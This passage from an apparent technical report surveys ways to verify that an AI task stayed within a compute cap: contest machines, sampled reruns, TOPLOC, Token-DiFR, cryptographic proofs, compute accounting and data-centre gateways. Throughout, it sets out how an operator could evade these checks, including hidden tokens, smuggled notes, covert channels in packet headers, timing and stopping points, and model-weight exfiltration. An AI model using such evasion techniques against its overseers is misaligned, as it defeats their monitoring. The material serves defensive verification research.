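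A checker could use such a formula to test a declaration. If an operator declared 900,000 tokens but generated 1,300,000 under the same conditions, the meter would show about 44% more energy than predicted. But the batch size and the amount of cached data normally come from the operator's software. An operator that left out 400,000 tokens could also claim smaller batches, which would raise the predicted energy per token and might account for the extra energy. The checker would need attested software, or another trusted record of how the model ran, to rule this out.

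The conversion also depends on the hardware. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* ran the same models on four machines. A pair of older RTX A6000 GPUs used three to four times as much energy for the same work as the GB10, a newer desktop chip. A cap in joules that was fair for the older machine would allow three to four times as many tokens on the newer one, so the parties would have to lower the cap whenever the operator bought more efficient chips.

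## Running, re-running or proving the declared work

Counters and power meters monitor a machine that the operator runs. A checker that runs the task on its own machine hardly needs a meter, because it can disconnect the machine from every network and stop the task after a set time.

### Contests on fixed machines

Some AI contests already work this way. ARC Prize is an annual contest for programs that solve unfamiliar puzzles, held on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests and supplies the computers. Teams submit code rather than answers. According to ARC Prize's documentation for ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 games track, Kaggle runs the code twice. The first run only checks that the code works. The second produces the score by having the program play a set of hidden games.

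Teams in that track can choose an ordinary processor, two NVIDIA T4 GPUs, one P100, or an RTX 6000, which Kaggle reserves for the games. Kaggle switches off internet access during the evaluation, so ARC Prize's rules exclude systems that call a model such as GPT or Claude over a network. Teams must also publish their code to win a prize.

The other track, ARC-AGI-2, uses static puzzles. One team's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) states that the team was limited to four NVIDIA L4 GPUs and 12 hours for 240 puzzles. The AI Mathematical Olympiad, a mathematics competition for AI models, also runs on Kaggle and has used the same format of submitted code and hidden problems.

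A compute cap is easy to apply when entries run on fixed machines. The 2025 contest drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). The organisers could hold every entry to the same limits without counting tokens.

### What a time limit bounds

Four chips running for 12 hours supply 172,800 chip-seconds, or an average of 720 for each of the 240 puzzles. An L4 has a peak of about 121 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the most computation available per puzzle is

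720 × 121 × 10^12 ≈ 8.7 × 10^16 operations.

With the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, that is enough for about 5.4 million tokens, or about twice as many in an 8-bit format. The limit covers hidden reasoning, failed calls and abandoned attempts even if nobody declares them, because they all have to run on the same chips in the same period.

The time limit does not show how much time a program used. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe an entry without a neural network that finishes all 240 puzzles on the contest hardware in under five minutes, less than 1% of the 12-hour limit. They used the spare time to run the previous year's winning system as well. The limit also applies to the whole set of puzzles, so a program could spend 11 hours on one of them. To cap the time spent on each task, a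 checker has to time each one separately.

For programs built on language models, the limit is often tight. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, an entrant writing as Trelis found that refining draft solutions would help only after hundreds or thousands of attempts per puzzle. A model with 4 billion parameters cannot make that many in 12 hours on four L4 GPUs, even with 8-bit numbers. ARC Prize's *GPT OSS on Kaggle* gives teams a template for using an open model with 120 billion parameters. It warns that the model runs slowly on the RTX hardware and advises teams to call it only for selected decisions. If a team sets the time limit for each game too high, the program may not produce its scorecard in time, in which case the whole run fails.

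The limit doesn't cover work done before the clock starts. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* describes generating more than 2.3 million practice puzzles to train a model. A contest can allow this because the scored puzzles are secret, so nobody can solve them in advance. A checker that enforces a limit on a real task would need similar secrecy. An operator that knew the task a week earlier could solve it on its own machines and load the answer as an ordinary data file.

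### Why closed models seldom fit

A company that sells access to a closed model would have to put the model's parameters, its most valuable secret, on a machine the checker controls. The model may need more chips than a contest provides, and serving software that the company also keeps secret. An agent that searches the web cannot do its normal work offline.

ARC Prize therefore tests closed models separately and reports what they cost to run. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a partly private set of games, at a cost of $26,000. That cost has the same weaknesses as any other dollar figure.

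Systems can achieve strong results offline. The winner of the 2026 Kaggle games contest scored 72.56%, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all the winning solutions can run offline. The two scores come from different test conditions, so they do not show which system is better.

A machine that both sides guard might suit a closed model better. Baker and colleagues say states would still have to build small clusters of this kind, which each party can physically secure against the other. Until they exist, most operators will run tasks on their own machines, and a checker will have to examine the work afterwards.

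### Re-running a random sample

Re-execution means running recorded work again to see whether it gives the recorded result. Because the checker wants to avoid repeating everything, it picks records at random after the operator can no longer change them:

1. For each call, the operator records the model version, the full input, the settings, the random seed and every token of the output, including hidden reasoning. For an agent, the input includes whatever its tools returned.
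2. The operator commits to the records with a hash tree like the one CoIn uses, and sends the checker the root.
3. The checker picks some records at random.
4. The operator reveals those records, and the checker confirms that they match the root.
5. The checker runs the same model on a trusted machine and compares the results.

If a fraction f of the records is false and the checker examines n of them, the chance that it finds at least one false record is

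1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 5% of the records are false, each pick has a 95% chance of being genuine. The chance that 60 picks are all genuine is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so the checker finds at least one false record about 95% of the time.

| Share of records that are false | Records to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers don't depend on the total number of records, so sampling is very efficient for an operator with millions of calls. The formula also assumes that a rerun always detects a false record. If reruns detect only half of them, the checker should replace f with f/2 and examine about twice as many records.

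Sampling is much less useful for a single task. Suppose a task has 100 calls and the operator has falsified one, which contains the entire overrun. Checking 60 different records finds it only 60% of the time. Picking records in proportion to their declared length would make detection less likely, because a record that understates its tokens looks short.

The checker can usually afford to rerun a single task in full. Generating text with a modern model costs a few dollars per million tokens, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). Checking is faster than generating because the checker already has the finished text and can feed it all to the model at once, as in prefill. *DiFR* cites an estimate that prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation.

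### Why honest reruns differ

Two machines can both do the declared work and still give different answers to the same question. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

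The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many other requests it is serving. Different orders give slightly different results, which occasionally changes which token scores highest, and every later token is then computed from different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave the same prompt to a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times, with random choice turned off, and got 80 different answers.

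Software that always adds in the same order can remove the problem on identical hardware, so the checker can demand an exact match. Exact matching is harder when the operator uses several kinds of chip or its own fast code. Alternatively, the checker can tolerate small differences. It feeds the operator's text to the model instead of generating a new answer, and tests at each position whether the model's calculations agree closely enough with the record.

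### TOPLOC: comparing values inside the model

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the numbers a model computes just before it chooses a token. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model computes 4,096 of these numbers for each token. Rounding affects large values less than small ones, so the operator saves only the 128 largest, once every 32 tokens. A compact encoding reduces them to 258 bytes, so a task of 1,000,000 tokens takes about 8 megabytes. Saving all the values for every token would take about 8 gigabytes.

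The checker recomputes the 128 values and compares them with the saved ones. A computer stores each value as an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The record fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents agree.

| What the tests changed | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only the chips or the attention software | At most 28 |
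| The prompt, by adding a hidden instruction | At least 67 |
| The model | At least 125 |

In tests by Ong and colleagues, the threshold separated every honest record from every altered one. Even a short hidden instruction to praise tacos made a record fail. The main hardware tests used 400 prompts with 512-token answers on three models, and those answers are far shorter than an agent task. Ong and colleagues also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model, and they expect minor changes to a prompt or a model to be much harder to detect.

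*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a practical use of TOPLOC in training a reasoning model on text generated by machines that the model's developers did not control. Validators audited that text up to 100 times faster than the machines had generated it. They could check batches at random, and they paid for valid batches and penalised invalid ones, which made cheating on any batch risky.

TOPLOC has an important weakness for enforcing a cap, because it checks whether the text is consistent with the declared model's calculations but not whether that model wrote it. An operator could generate text some other way, run it through the declared model once, and save valid values. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could use a cheaper model this way. An operator evading a cap could instead use a larger model, or keep the best parts of many attempts.

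### Token-DiFR: checking how the model chose each token

Karvonen and colleagues address this weakness with a method called Token-DiFR. A language model gives every possible next token a score. In the common procedure they studied, the software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A starting number, called the seed, fully determines the noise, so a checker with the same model, text and seed can work out which token the operator's machine should have picked.

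The test measures how far the recorded token falls short:

gap = total for the checker's token − total for the recorded token.

Suppose the checker's best token has a total of 5.30 and the recorded token has 5.28. The gap is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If the recorded token's total were 2.50, the gap would be 2.80, too large for rounding to be a plausible explanation. When the two tokens are the same, the gap is zero. The checker limits the effect of extreme gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from honest machines.

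More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The researchers then introduced deliberate faults into three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each setup. They set the test to raise false alarms at most 1% of the time.

| Fault | Tokens needed for reliable detection |
|---|---|
| Parameters stored in 4 bits, or the wrong seed | 100 to 500 |
| Cache stored in 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 |
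| Slightly too much randomness, 30-billion-parameter model, mixed hardware | Not reliably detected |

The first two rows are for the two 8-billion-parameter models. On matching hardware, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the slight excess randomness in the larger model. A related method, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit parameters from two tokens by comparing values inside the model. But like TOPLOC, it does not check how the model sampled its tokens.

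Karvonen and colleagues did not test whether their method would reveal missing text, but the mathematics suggests that it often would. Suppose a model writes 1,300 reasoning tokens and the operator deletes 400 from the middle before committing to the record. Every token after the cut would be checked against the wrong noise, as if the operator had used the wrong seed. If several hundred tokens follow the cut, the checker should detect the deletion, whereas CoIn's audit would miss it.

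An operator could still cut text from the end of an output and claim it hit a length limit. It could also try ten seeds and report only the best attempt, unless the checker assigns the seed for each call. Even then, it could paste notes from secret work into the prompt of a recorded call, and the rerun would match the record exactly.

### Conditions for a useful rerun

The checker needs the model's parameters, so outsiders can use these methods freely only on open models. For a closed model, the rerun would have to happen on a guarded machine or inside attested hardware. The checker also needs the exact procedure for picking tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers of open models adopt a standard one.

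A customer doesn't need a shared seed if they set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. But a dishonest provider could recognise such requests and behave honestly only for them. A checker therefore learns more from sampling the task's real records than from sending test questions.

Deliberate deception is a harder problem. Baker and colleagues list testing for code and data designed to fool a partial rerun as an open research problem. An operator that writes its own software can hide such tricks in many places, and the experiments on TOPLOC and Token-DiFR covered only a few kinds of cheating.

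### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof lets the checker confirm a result without running the model or seeing its parameters. The operator first publishes a commitment to the parameters. For each call, it then proves that the committed model produces the given output from the given input. A *zero-knowledge* proof reveals nothing about the parameters beyond what the proven statement itself reveals. The operator can also hide the input and output, so that the checker sees only commitments to them and a token count.

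To make the proof, the operator translates the model's calculation into a long list of simple equations over whole numbers. The values from an honest run satisfy all of them. The proof system combines the equations so that a false value anywhere would almost certainly make a short final check fail. The checker performs only that check. The proof covers every step of the calculation, unlike a random sample of calls.

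The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to make the proof. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, put it at 1,000 times the original computation or more, because every elementary step needs computationally heavy cryptography.

Published results for language models far exceed that minimum. Karvonen and colleagues cite ZKTorch, a 2025 system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They also cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that takes 986 seconds to commit to its values and 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Ong and colleagues describe the 803 seconds as the time to check the proof, but Anchuri and colleagues report that making the proof takes about 15 minutes, which fits Karvonen and colleagues' reading better.

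At ZKTorch's rate, proving a task of 1,000,000 tokens would take about 84 years on the same equipment. Ong and colleagues extrapolate zkLLM's figures to 23 days and 18 days for a single answer of 2,000 tokens. Both calculations treat every token as a separate pass. An operator could probably save a lot of time by proving one pass over the finished text, which is also how re-execution is made fast. But even if proving were a thousand times faster, the million-token task would still take about a month.

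An operator can postpone the proofs and make them only for audited calls, as TokenProv does with its narrower proofs of the accounting. This reduces the total amount of proving but brings back the sampling problem. The proving machines also do a lot of computation themselves, which a checker that limits the whole facility's computation would have to account for.

### A cheaper proof with a weaker guarantee

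In March 2026, Anchuri and colleagues proposed a protocol that checks a few random parts of the calculation instead of all of it. A neural network is a series of layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies the values from the previous layer by the model's parameters, adds them up, and applies a simple function to the total. The protocol has four steps:

1. The operator runs the model and saves the value of every neuron. It commits to all of these values with a hash tree and sends the root along with the output.
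2. The checker sends a random number, which determines a path through the network. The path starts at one output neuron and goes back one layer at a time to the input.
3. For each neuron on the path, the operator reveals its value, the values that fed into it, and the parameters that connect them. It also supplies the hashes that tie these to its commitments.
4. The checker recomputes each neuron on the path and rejects the answer if any value is wrong.

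Anchuri and colleagues found that when an operator runs a different model, the errors tend to show up only in the later layers. Checking isolated neurons at random would be simpler than checking a path, but a check in an early layer would often miss the substitution. A path always includes the later layers and ends at the input, which the operator cannot alter.

This reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds, though the proofs are somewhat larger. Anchuri and colleagues tested the idea on an image classifier and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The paths distinguished the declared model from the substitutes in every case. The researchers also tried three ways of forging the saved values to hide a wrong output, and none succeeded on the millions of paths they examined.

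The guarantee is weaker because it mainly covers operators that run a substantially different model. An operator that can forge the values freely might change only one neuron. If the widest layer has N neurons, one path has at most a 1-in-N chance of passing through the change. Using the same formula as for sampled records, the checker would need more than 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of catching the change when N = 4,096. Anchuri and colleagues leave full protection for language models as an open problem. They argue that a low chance of detection can still deter an operator that makes many calls and faces a heavy penalty.

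The protocol is not zero-knowledge either, because each path reveals some of the model's parameters and internal values. A company that answered thousands of these checks would gradually disclose more of its model. Anchuri and colleagues discuss ways to add secrecy, which would increase the protocol's overhead.

Another method uses two servers, at least one of which must be honest. If their answers differ, the checker repeatedly halves the range of steps to find where their calculations diverge. About 33 halvings narrow 8 billion steps to one, which the checker can compute itself. This method needs no heavy cryptography, but two servers run by the same operator could return the same false answer.

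### From a verified record to an amount

A verified record gives the checker two things it can turn into operations: the model and the number of tokens. Suppose the operator declares 900,000 tokens on the 8-billion-parameter model, and a rerun or a proof confirms them all. The task then required at least

2 × 8 × 10^9 × 900,000 = 1.44 × 10^16 operations.

This number counts only the operations that the model's algorithm requires, and the operator's chips may have executed more. Many services speed up generation with a small model that drafts several tokens ahead, which the large model then accepts or rejects. Rejected drafts use computation but do not appear in the final text. Karvonen and colleagues did not test their method on this technique.

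The checker cannot determine chip time or energy from the record either. The checker's machine processes the finished text in one pass, while the operator's machine generated it token by token, possibly alongside dozens of other requests. A rerun can help the checker estimate how much energy the declared work should have used, but only if it reproduces the operator's conditions.

Neither a rerun nor a proof shows when the work took place. An operator could produce a record on Monday and submit it on Friday to account for a chip that was really doing other work. To rule this out, the checker can issue a fresh seed just before each call, which a record made earlier would not match, and require the operator to commit to the output soon afterwards.

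The figure of 1.44 × 10^16 operations is a minimum. If the operator used another 400,000 tokens in an unrecorded call, every rerun would still match and every proof would still be valid. In a contest, the time limit and the isolated machine limit total compute, so any unrecorded calls have to fit within that total. An operator working in its own data centre has no such limit, so the checker has to find out what else its chips could have been doing.

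## Ruling out undeclared computation

The checker has two ways to deal with calls that the operator never recorded. It can try to work out how much spare capacity the operator's chips had, a method called compute accounting, or try to stop the results of unrecorded work from leaving the machines.

### Compute accounting

The checker estimates all the computation a facility's chips did or could have done, then subtracts the declared work it has verified. The remainder is what the operator could have hidden. Baker and colleagues developed this method for agreements between states. If declared jobs account for nearly all the computation, the operator cannot also have run a large secret job. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the operator has to show that too few unverified operations or chip-hours remain for a violation.

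No instrument gives the total directly. A chip may use anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of its peak arithmetic, depending on the work. Baker and colleagues propose three ways around this:

| What the checker totals | What it subtracts | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in which the chips were active | The hours that the declared operations would take at the best achievable speed | The operator ran the declared work efficiently |
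| Operations estimated from power draw | The declared operations, plus a fixed allowance for repeats | The chips repeated no more work than the allowance |
| Hours in which the chips were active | Hours whose physical readings match a verified job | Nobody can fit a job into fewer hours and keep the same readings |

Take a facility with 1,000 A100s that run for a day, which makes 24,000 chip-hours. The operator declares 7.75 × 10^21 operations, and reruns of a random sample support the figure. At 30% of its peak, an A100 performs about 3.37 × 10^17 operations an hour, so the declared work explains

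7.75 × 10^21 ÷ (3.37 × 10^17) ≈ 23,000 chip-hours.

That leaves 1,000 chip-hours unexplained, enough to run about 21,000 tasks at the running example's cap of 1,000,000 tokens (1.6 × 10^16 operations) per task.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 30%. If the chips ran at 40%, they finished the declared work in 17,250 chip-hours, which left 6,750 free for undeclared work. The checker should therefore assume a high speed, but an honest operator that runs at 30% will then be unable to explain 6,750 chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what operators can achieve in practice and giving slower operators technical help to reach it, perhaps with compensation. For inference, the checker would probably need separate assumptions for reading prompts and generating text, because they use the chip very differently.

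### Repeated operations and inflated declarations

Power draw can be used to estimate how many operations the chips executed, but not whether some of those operations repeated earlier work. In the earlier example of a training run declared at 10^25 operations, the chips executed 1.5 × 10^25. The operator may have recomputed results, as it claims, or it may have kept them in memory and used the other 5 × 10^24 operations for something else. Those operations would be enough for more than 300 million capped tasks.

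Baker and colleagues would set a limit in advance on the ratio of operations executed to operations required. A limit of 1 would forbid all recomputation, which would make training much less efficient. Inference normally doesn't recompute anything, so a limit of 1 is easier to accept there, although it would need an allowance for rejected drafts from a small helper model.

An operator can also overstate its declared computation. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls that each include the same 10,000-token history. The calls appear to process 1,000,000 tokens of history, but with a cache the chips process only 10,000. If the checker credits the history in all 100 calls, the operator can hide 990,000 tokens' worth of undeclared computation, almost the entire cap. Baker and colleagues propose looking for near-duplicate jobs and requiring operators to make reasonable use of caching.

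Baker and colleagues describe two other tricks. An operator could submit code containing useless calculations that it never ran, or declare a model whose outputs it can predict with less computation than running the model would take. Requiring the model's intermediate values to match would help against the second trick. They consider the useless calculations the hardest of these tricks to counter, because someone has to find them in the code.

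Even an accurate physical reading may fit more than one job. In a simplified example from the same report, one server's readings fit either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and another's fit either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator declares 100 operations of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but the first actually did 200 of B and the second did 200 of A. Both declarations fit the readings, so the operator can hide half of the work. The checker could reject inefficient pairings of job and server, since an honest operator would have little reason to choose them.

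### One task beside the remainder

The 1,000 unexplained chip-hours in the example are about 4% of the facility's day. That may be tolerable under a limit on training frontier models, because such training takes thousands of chips for months. For a cap on one task, the table shows how much work an unexplained 1% represents, assuming the chips run at 30% of their peak.

| Chips in the account | Total work | Unexplained 1% |
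|---|---|---|
| One A100 for 170 seconds | 1 capped task | 10,000 tokens |
| One A100 for a day | About 500 capped tasks | 5 capped tasks |
| 1,000 A100s for a day | About 505,000 capped tasks | About 5,000 capped tasks |
| 1,000 A100s for two months | About 30 million capped tasks | About 300,000 capped tasks |

The checker would have to keep measurement error below 0.0002% to notice one extra task in a day's work by 1,000 chips. Ordinary variation is thousands of times larger. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day, according to a report that Baker and colleagues cite. Kimpson and colleagues derived an upper bound on hidden work from power readings, but it is also too loose to reveal one extra task.

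Baker and colleagues do not claim this kind of precision. They recommend external sensors for cases where a small undeclared fraction of computation is not a major concern. Narrower margins might require making and installing millions of sensors, one on every data-centre AI chip.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a way to avoid some of the subtraction. If the network allows fast communication only within groups of, say, 128 chips, those groups cannot efficiently join one large training run, whatever else they compute. This doesn't help with a capped inference task, because the whole task may fit on one chip.

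The account also has to include every chip the operator can use. Because few companies make these chips, the same report recommends tracking them from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. It also recommends having inspectors count the chips at each site. According to the report, universal control is probably infeasible for models that run on consumer hardware. An 8-billion-parameter model is small enough to run on many gaming computers, so a checker could account for every data centre in a country and still miss extra computation done on one of those computers.

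### Controlling what leaves the machines

Hidden computation is of little use to an operator that cannot get the results out. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 proposal from the machine-learning conference ICML, therefore limits how much unexplained information can leave:

1. The operator isolates its computers so that all their network traffic passes through a device belonging to the checker, called an interlock.
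2. The traffic is encrypted. The interlock records a cryptographic commitment to it, so the operator cannot later substitute different traffic.
3. From time to time, the checker picks an output at random and challenges the operator to explain it.
4. The operator has to show that a permitted computation, run on the recorded inputs, predicts that output well.
5. Whatever the computation fails to predict is the room that the operator had for sending out something else.

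The proposal outlines the architecture, possible attacks and a plan for a prototype. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a related design and describes the device in more detail. The device is a gateway between a data centre and the outside world. It hashes the contents of every message and sends only the hashes to the checker, while the operator keeps the data in case of a challenge.

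The gateway must also block messages hidden in packet headers and timing. The sender can freely choose the values of some header fields, so an operator could encode a message in them. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers. If either party chose the numbers alone, it could hide a message in them, so each party commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The gaps between packets could also carry a message, so the gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

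Neither side has to trust the other's processors. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides the light in a fibre, gives the operator a copy of everything the gateway sends to the checker. The operator can confirm that the messages contain only hashes but cannot alter the checker's copy.

### Why predictable outputs leave less room

Suppose the declared model, the input and the random seed determine that the next token is "Paris". The operator can send only "Paris", so the token carries no hidden message. If small rounding differences make "Paris" and "France" equally acceptable, the operator can send one bit by choosing "Paris" for no or "France" for yes.

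Without any check, a freely chosen token from Qwen3-30B can carry about 17 bits of information, because the model has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied how an attacker could smuggle a model's parameters out in its answers, and how recomputing those answers would limit this. From their results, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that recomputation leaves room for about 0.1 bits per token.

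That is still a lot for a large facility. With 200,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden capacity is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which every GPU is generating text and the operator controls every output.

For one task, even a small leak can matter because the answer may be very short compared with the work behind it. A 20,000-token output at 0.1 bits per token could carry 2,000 bits, or 250 characters of plain text. An operator could use 400,000 hidden tokens to make a hard decision and then signal the result with a single bit. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway does not directly prevent hidden work, but they recognise this risk and recommend separate checks on how much the chips are computing.

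The estimate of 0.1 bits could fall. Cankaya showed that software can predict and reproduce a GPU's rounding decisions exactly, which would remove the choice between "Paris" and "France". The operator would have to record details such as which requests it batched together, the versions of its low-level code, and its random seeds. DeepSeek has released code that gives the same result for a request whatever else is in the batch, reportedly with little loss of speed.

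An operator could still send hidden messages by cutting an answer short, blaming a hardware fault, and using the stopping point as a code. Cankaya and colleagues estimate about 96 hardware failures a day among 200,000 GPUs. If each failure could carry 13 bits, the total would be about 1,250 bits a day, or roughly 156 characters. The checker could look for suspicious failure rates, but a single yes-or-no message would be hard to notice. The gateway also cannot stop signals sent by radio or through power lines, so the building would need physical monitoring.

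The gateway doesn't limit information entering the facility either, so it would not stop an operator from putting the results of outside work into a prompt.

### Recomputing without exposing secrets

To check an output, someone has to rerun the model on the original input. The operator wants to protect its model and its customers' data, while the checker wants to be sure that the rerun is genuine. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* offers three solutions:

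- **The operator recomputes inside an enclosure that the checker controls.** The model stays on the operator's hardware. The enclosure can prevent the operator from feeding that hardware a prepared answer.
- **The checker recomputes inside an enclosure that the operator controls.** The checker can rely on its own hardware, and the enclosure can prevent that hardware from sending the operator's secrets out.
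- **The operator supplies a zero-knowledge proof.** Neither side needs an enclosure, but making the proofs takes far more computation than the original work.

*If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a sealed audit room inside the data centre that combines elements of both enclosures. The operator sends the model and the input to the room, where the operator and the checker each rerun the calculation on their own computer. The checker's computer may send out only a signed verdict, which the operator can read before passing it on. If the rerun fails, a neutral third party's computer could examine the data, or a human team could visit.

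For random audits, the essay uses a short form of the earlier sampling formula. After n clean audits, the checker can be 95% confident that less than 3/n of the traffic is false, so 10,000 clean audits put the limit at 0.03%. If traffic were proportional to computation, that limit would still allow about 150 capped tasks a day at the facility with 1,000 A100s.

### A dedicated machine for one task

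The checker can avoid most of the facility's uncertainty by putting the task on a machine used for nothing else. Combining the two approaches gives the following procedure:

1. The checker inspects the machine, removes or erases any storage that could hold prepared answers, and leaves one network link, which passes through its recording device.
2. The operator loads a model and software that it has already committed to. The checker then sends the task and assigns the random seeds.
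3. The device records everything that enters or leaves, including web pages and the results of other tools.
4. At the end of the task or the time limit, the checker cuts the link and the machine stops.
5. The two sides rerun every recorded call in an audit room and confirm that the outputs follow from the inputs.

Under the time limit alone, an operator could run dozens of secret attempts alongside the declared one with little delay. A chip serving one conversation has to read all 16 gigabytes of the model's parameters for each new token. An A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory reads about 2 terabytes a second, so it can generate at most about 125 tokens a second. If nearly all of the 1,000,000 tokens are generated one at a time, the task needs at least 8,000 seconds, or 2.2 hours. At its arithmetic peak, the chip could do the work of about 156 capped tasks in that time.

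The reruns make those attempts nearly useless. The operator cannot replace the declared answer with a better one, because a rerun with the recorded input and assigned seed would not produce the better answer. It also cannot add notes from a secret attempt to a later prompt, because the checker reconstructs each prompt from recorded traffic and earlier verified outputs. If the cap is meant to limit the computation itself, and not just what the operator gains from it, the checker would also need attested software or a power meter on the machine.

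Web access is the weakest point, since the operator could publish notes from secret work on a website and have the agent read them. The checker could restrict the agent to pages saved before the task began, or have a neutral party fetch pages for the agent.

With these precautions, the checker can verify that a particular answer came from a process that stayed within the cap. It cannot rule out that the operator also worked on the problem on another machine. This doesn't matter to a contest organiser, who counts only the answer from the sealed machine. A government that wants to stop a rival from using more compute than the cap allows anywhere would have to find or account for all the rival's other chips.

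### Costs and confidentiality

Running the task alone takes about 47 times the 170 seconds of chip time in the original example. A customer might accept this for an occasional important task, but a company serving millions of people could not run every request this way. The company could reduce the waste by putting several capped tasks on one isolated machine and recording them all, though any unexplained capacity would be shared among them.

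The recording equipment should be cheap by comparison. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with less spent on parts. One server, one gateway and one verification machine would be enough for a first test. They have simulated part of the gateway in software, at about 39 million bits per second, but the full setup still needs testing. A streaming service adds about 200 bytes of packaging to each token, so the recording of a task with 1,000,000 output tokens would take up roughly 200 megabytes. At that rate, the 200,000-GPU facility would produce about 7 petabytes a day. Cankaya and colleagues still consider the cost of storing this much data a negligible part of a data centre's cost.

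Operators are more likely to object to exposing their secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that in a world that needs such agreements, AI code and models may be among a government's most closely guarded information. Even an audit room that is secure in principle could leak. The report estimates that a data centre both sides trust would take one to six years to develop. Inspectors could begin sooner by reading the code themselves, but the operator would have to reveal much more.

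The designers mainly reply that the checker doesn't need the data outside the facility. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the checker receives only signed hashes of the evidence. The operator keeps the evidence and opens a random part of it in a secure environment. Customers may still object that the operator has to keep their prompts for as long as the agreement requires.

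To analyse traffic between chips, a checker needs the traffic unencrypted or needs the keys, but confidential computing is designed to hide that traffic. Baker and colleagues suggest turning confidential computing off during normal operation and testing it occasionally on a small part of the hardware. Cankaya and colleagues would instead let the operator store the keys and use them later in the audit room, so the traffic can stay encrypted while the service is running.

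Baker and colleagues also warn that verification can centralise information and power. One of their safeguards is to monitor only large-scale computing. A compute cap on individual tasks would require the checker to have records of work small enough for one person to run on one chip, so it would remove that safeguard unless it applied only to a few designated tasks.
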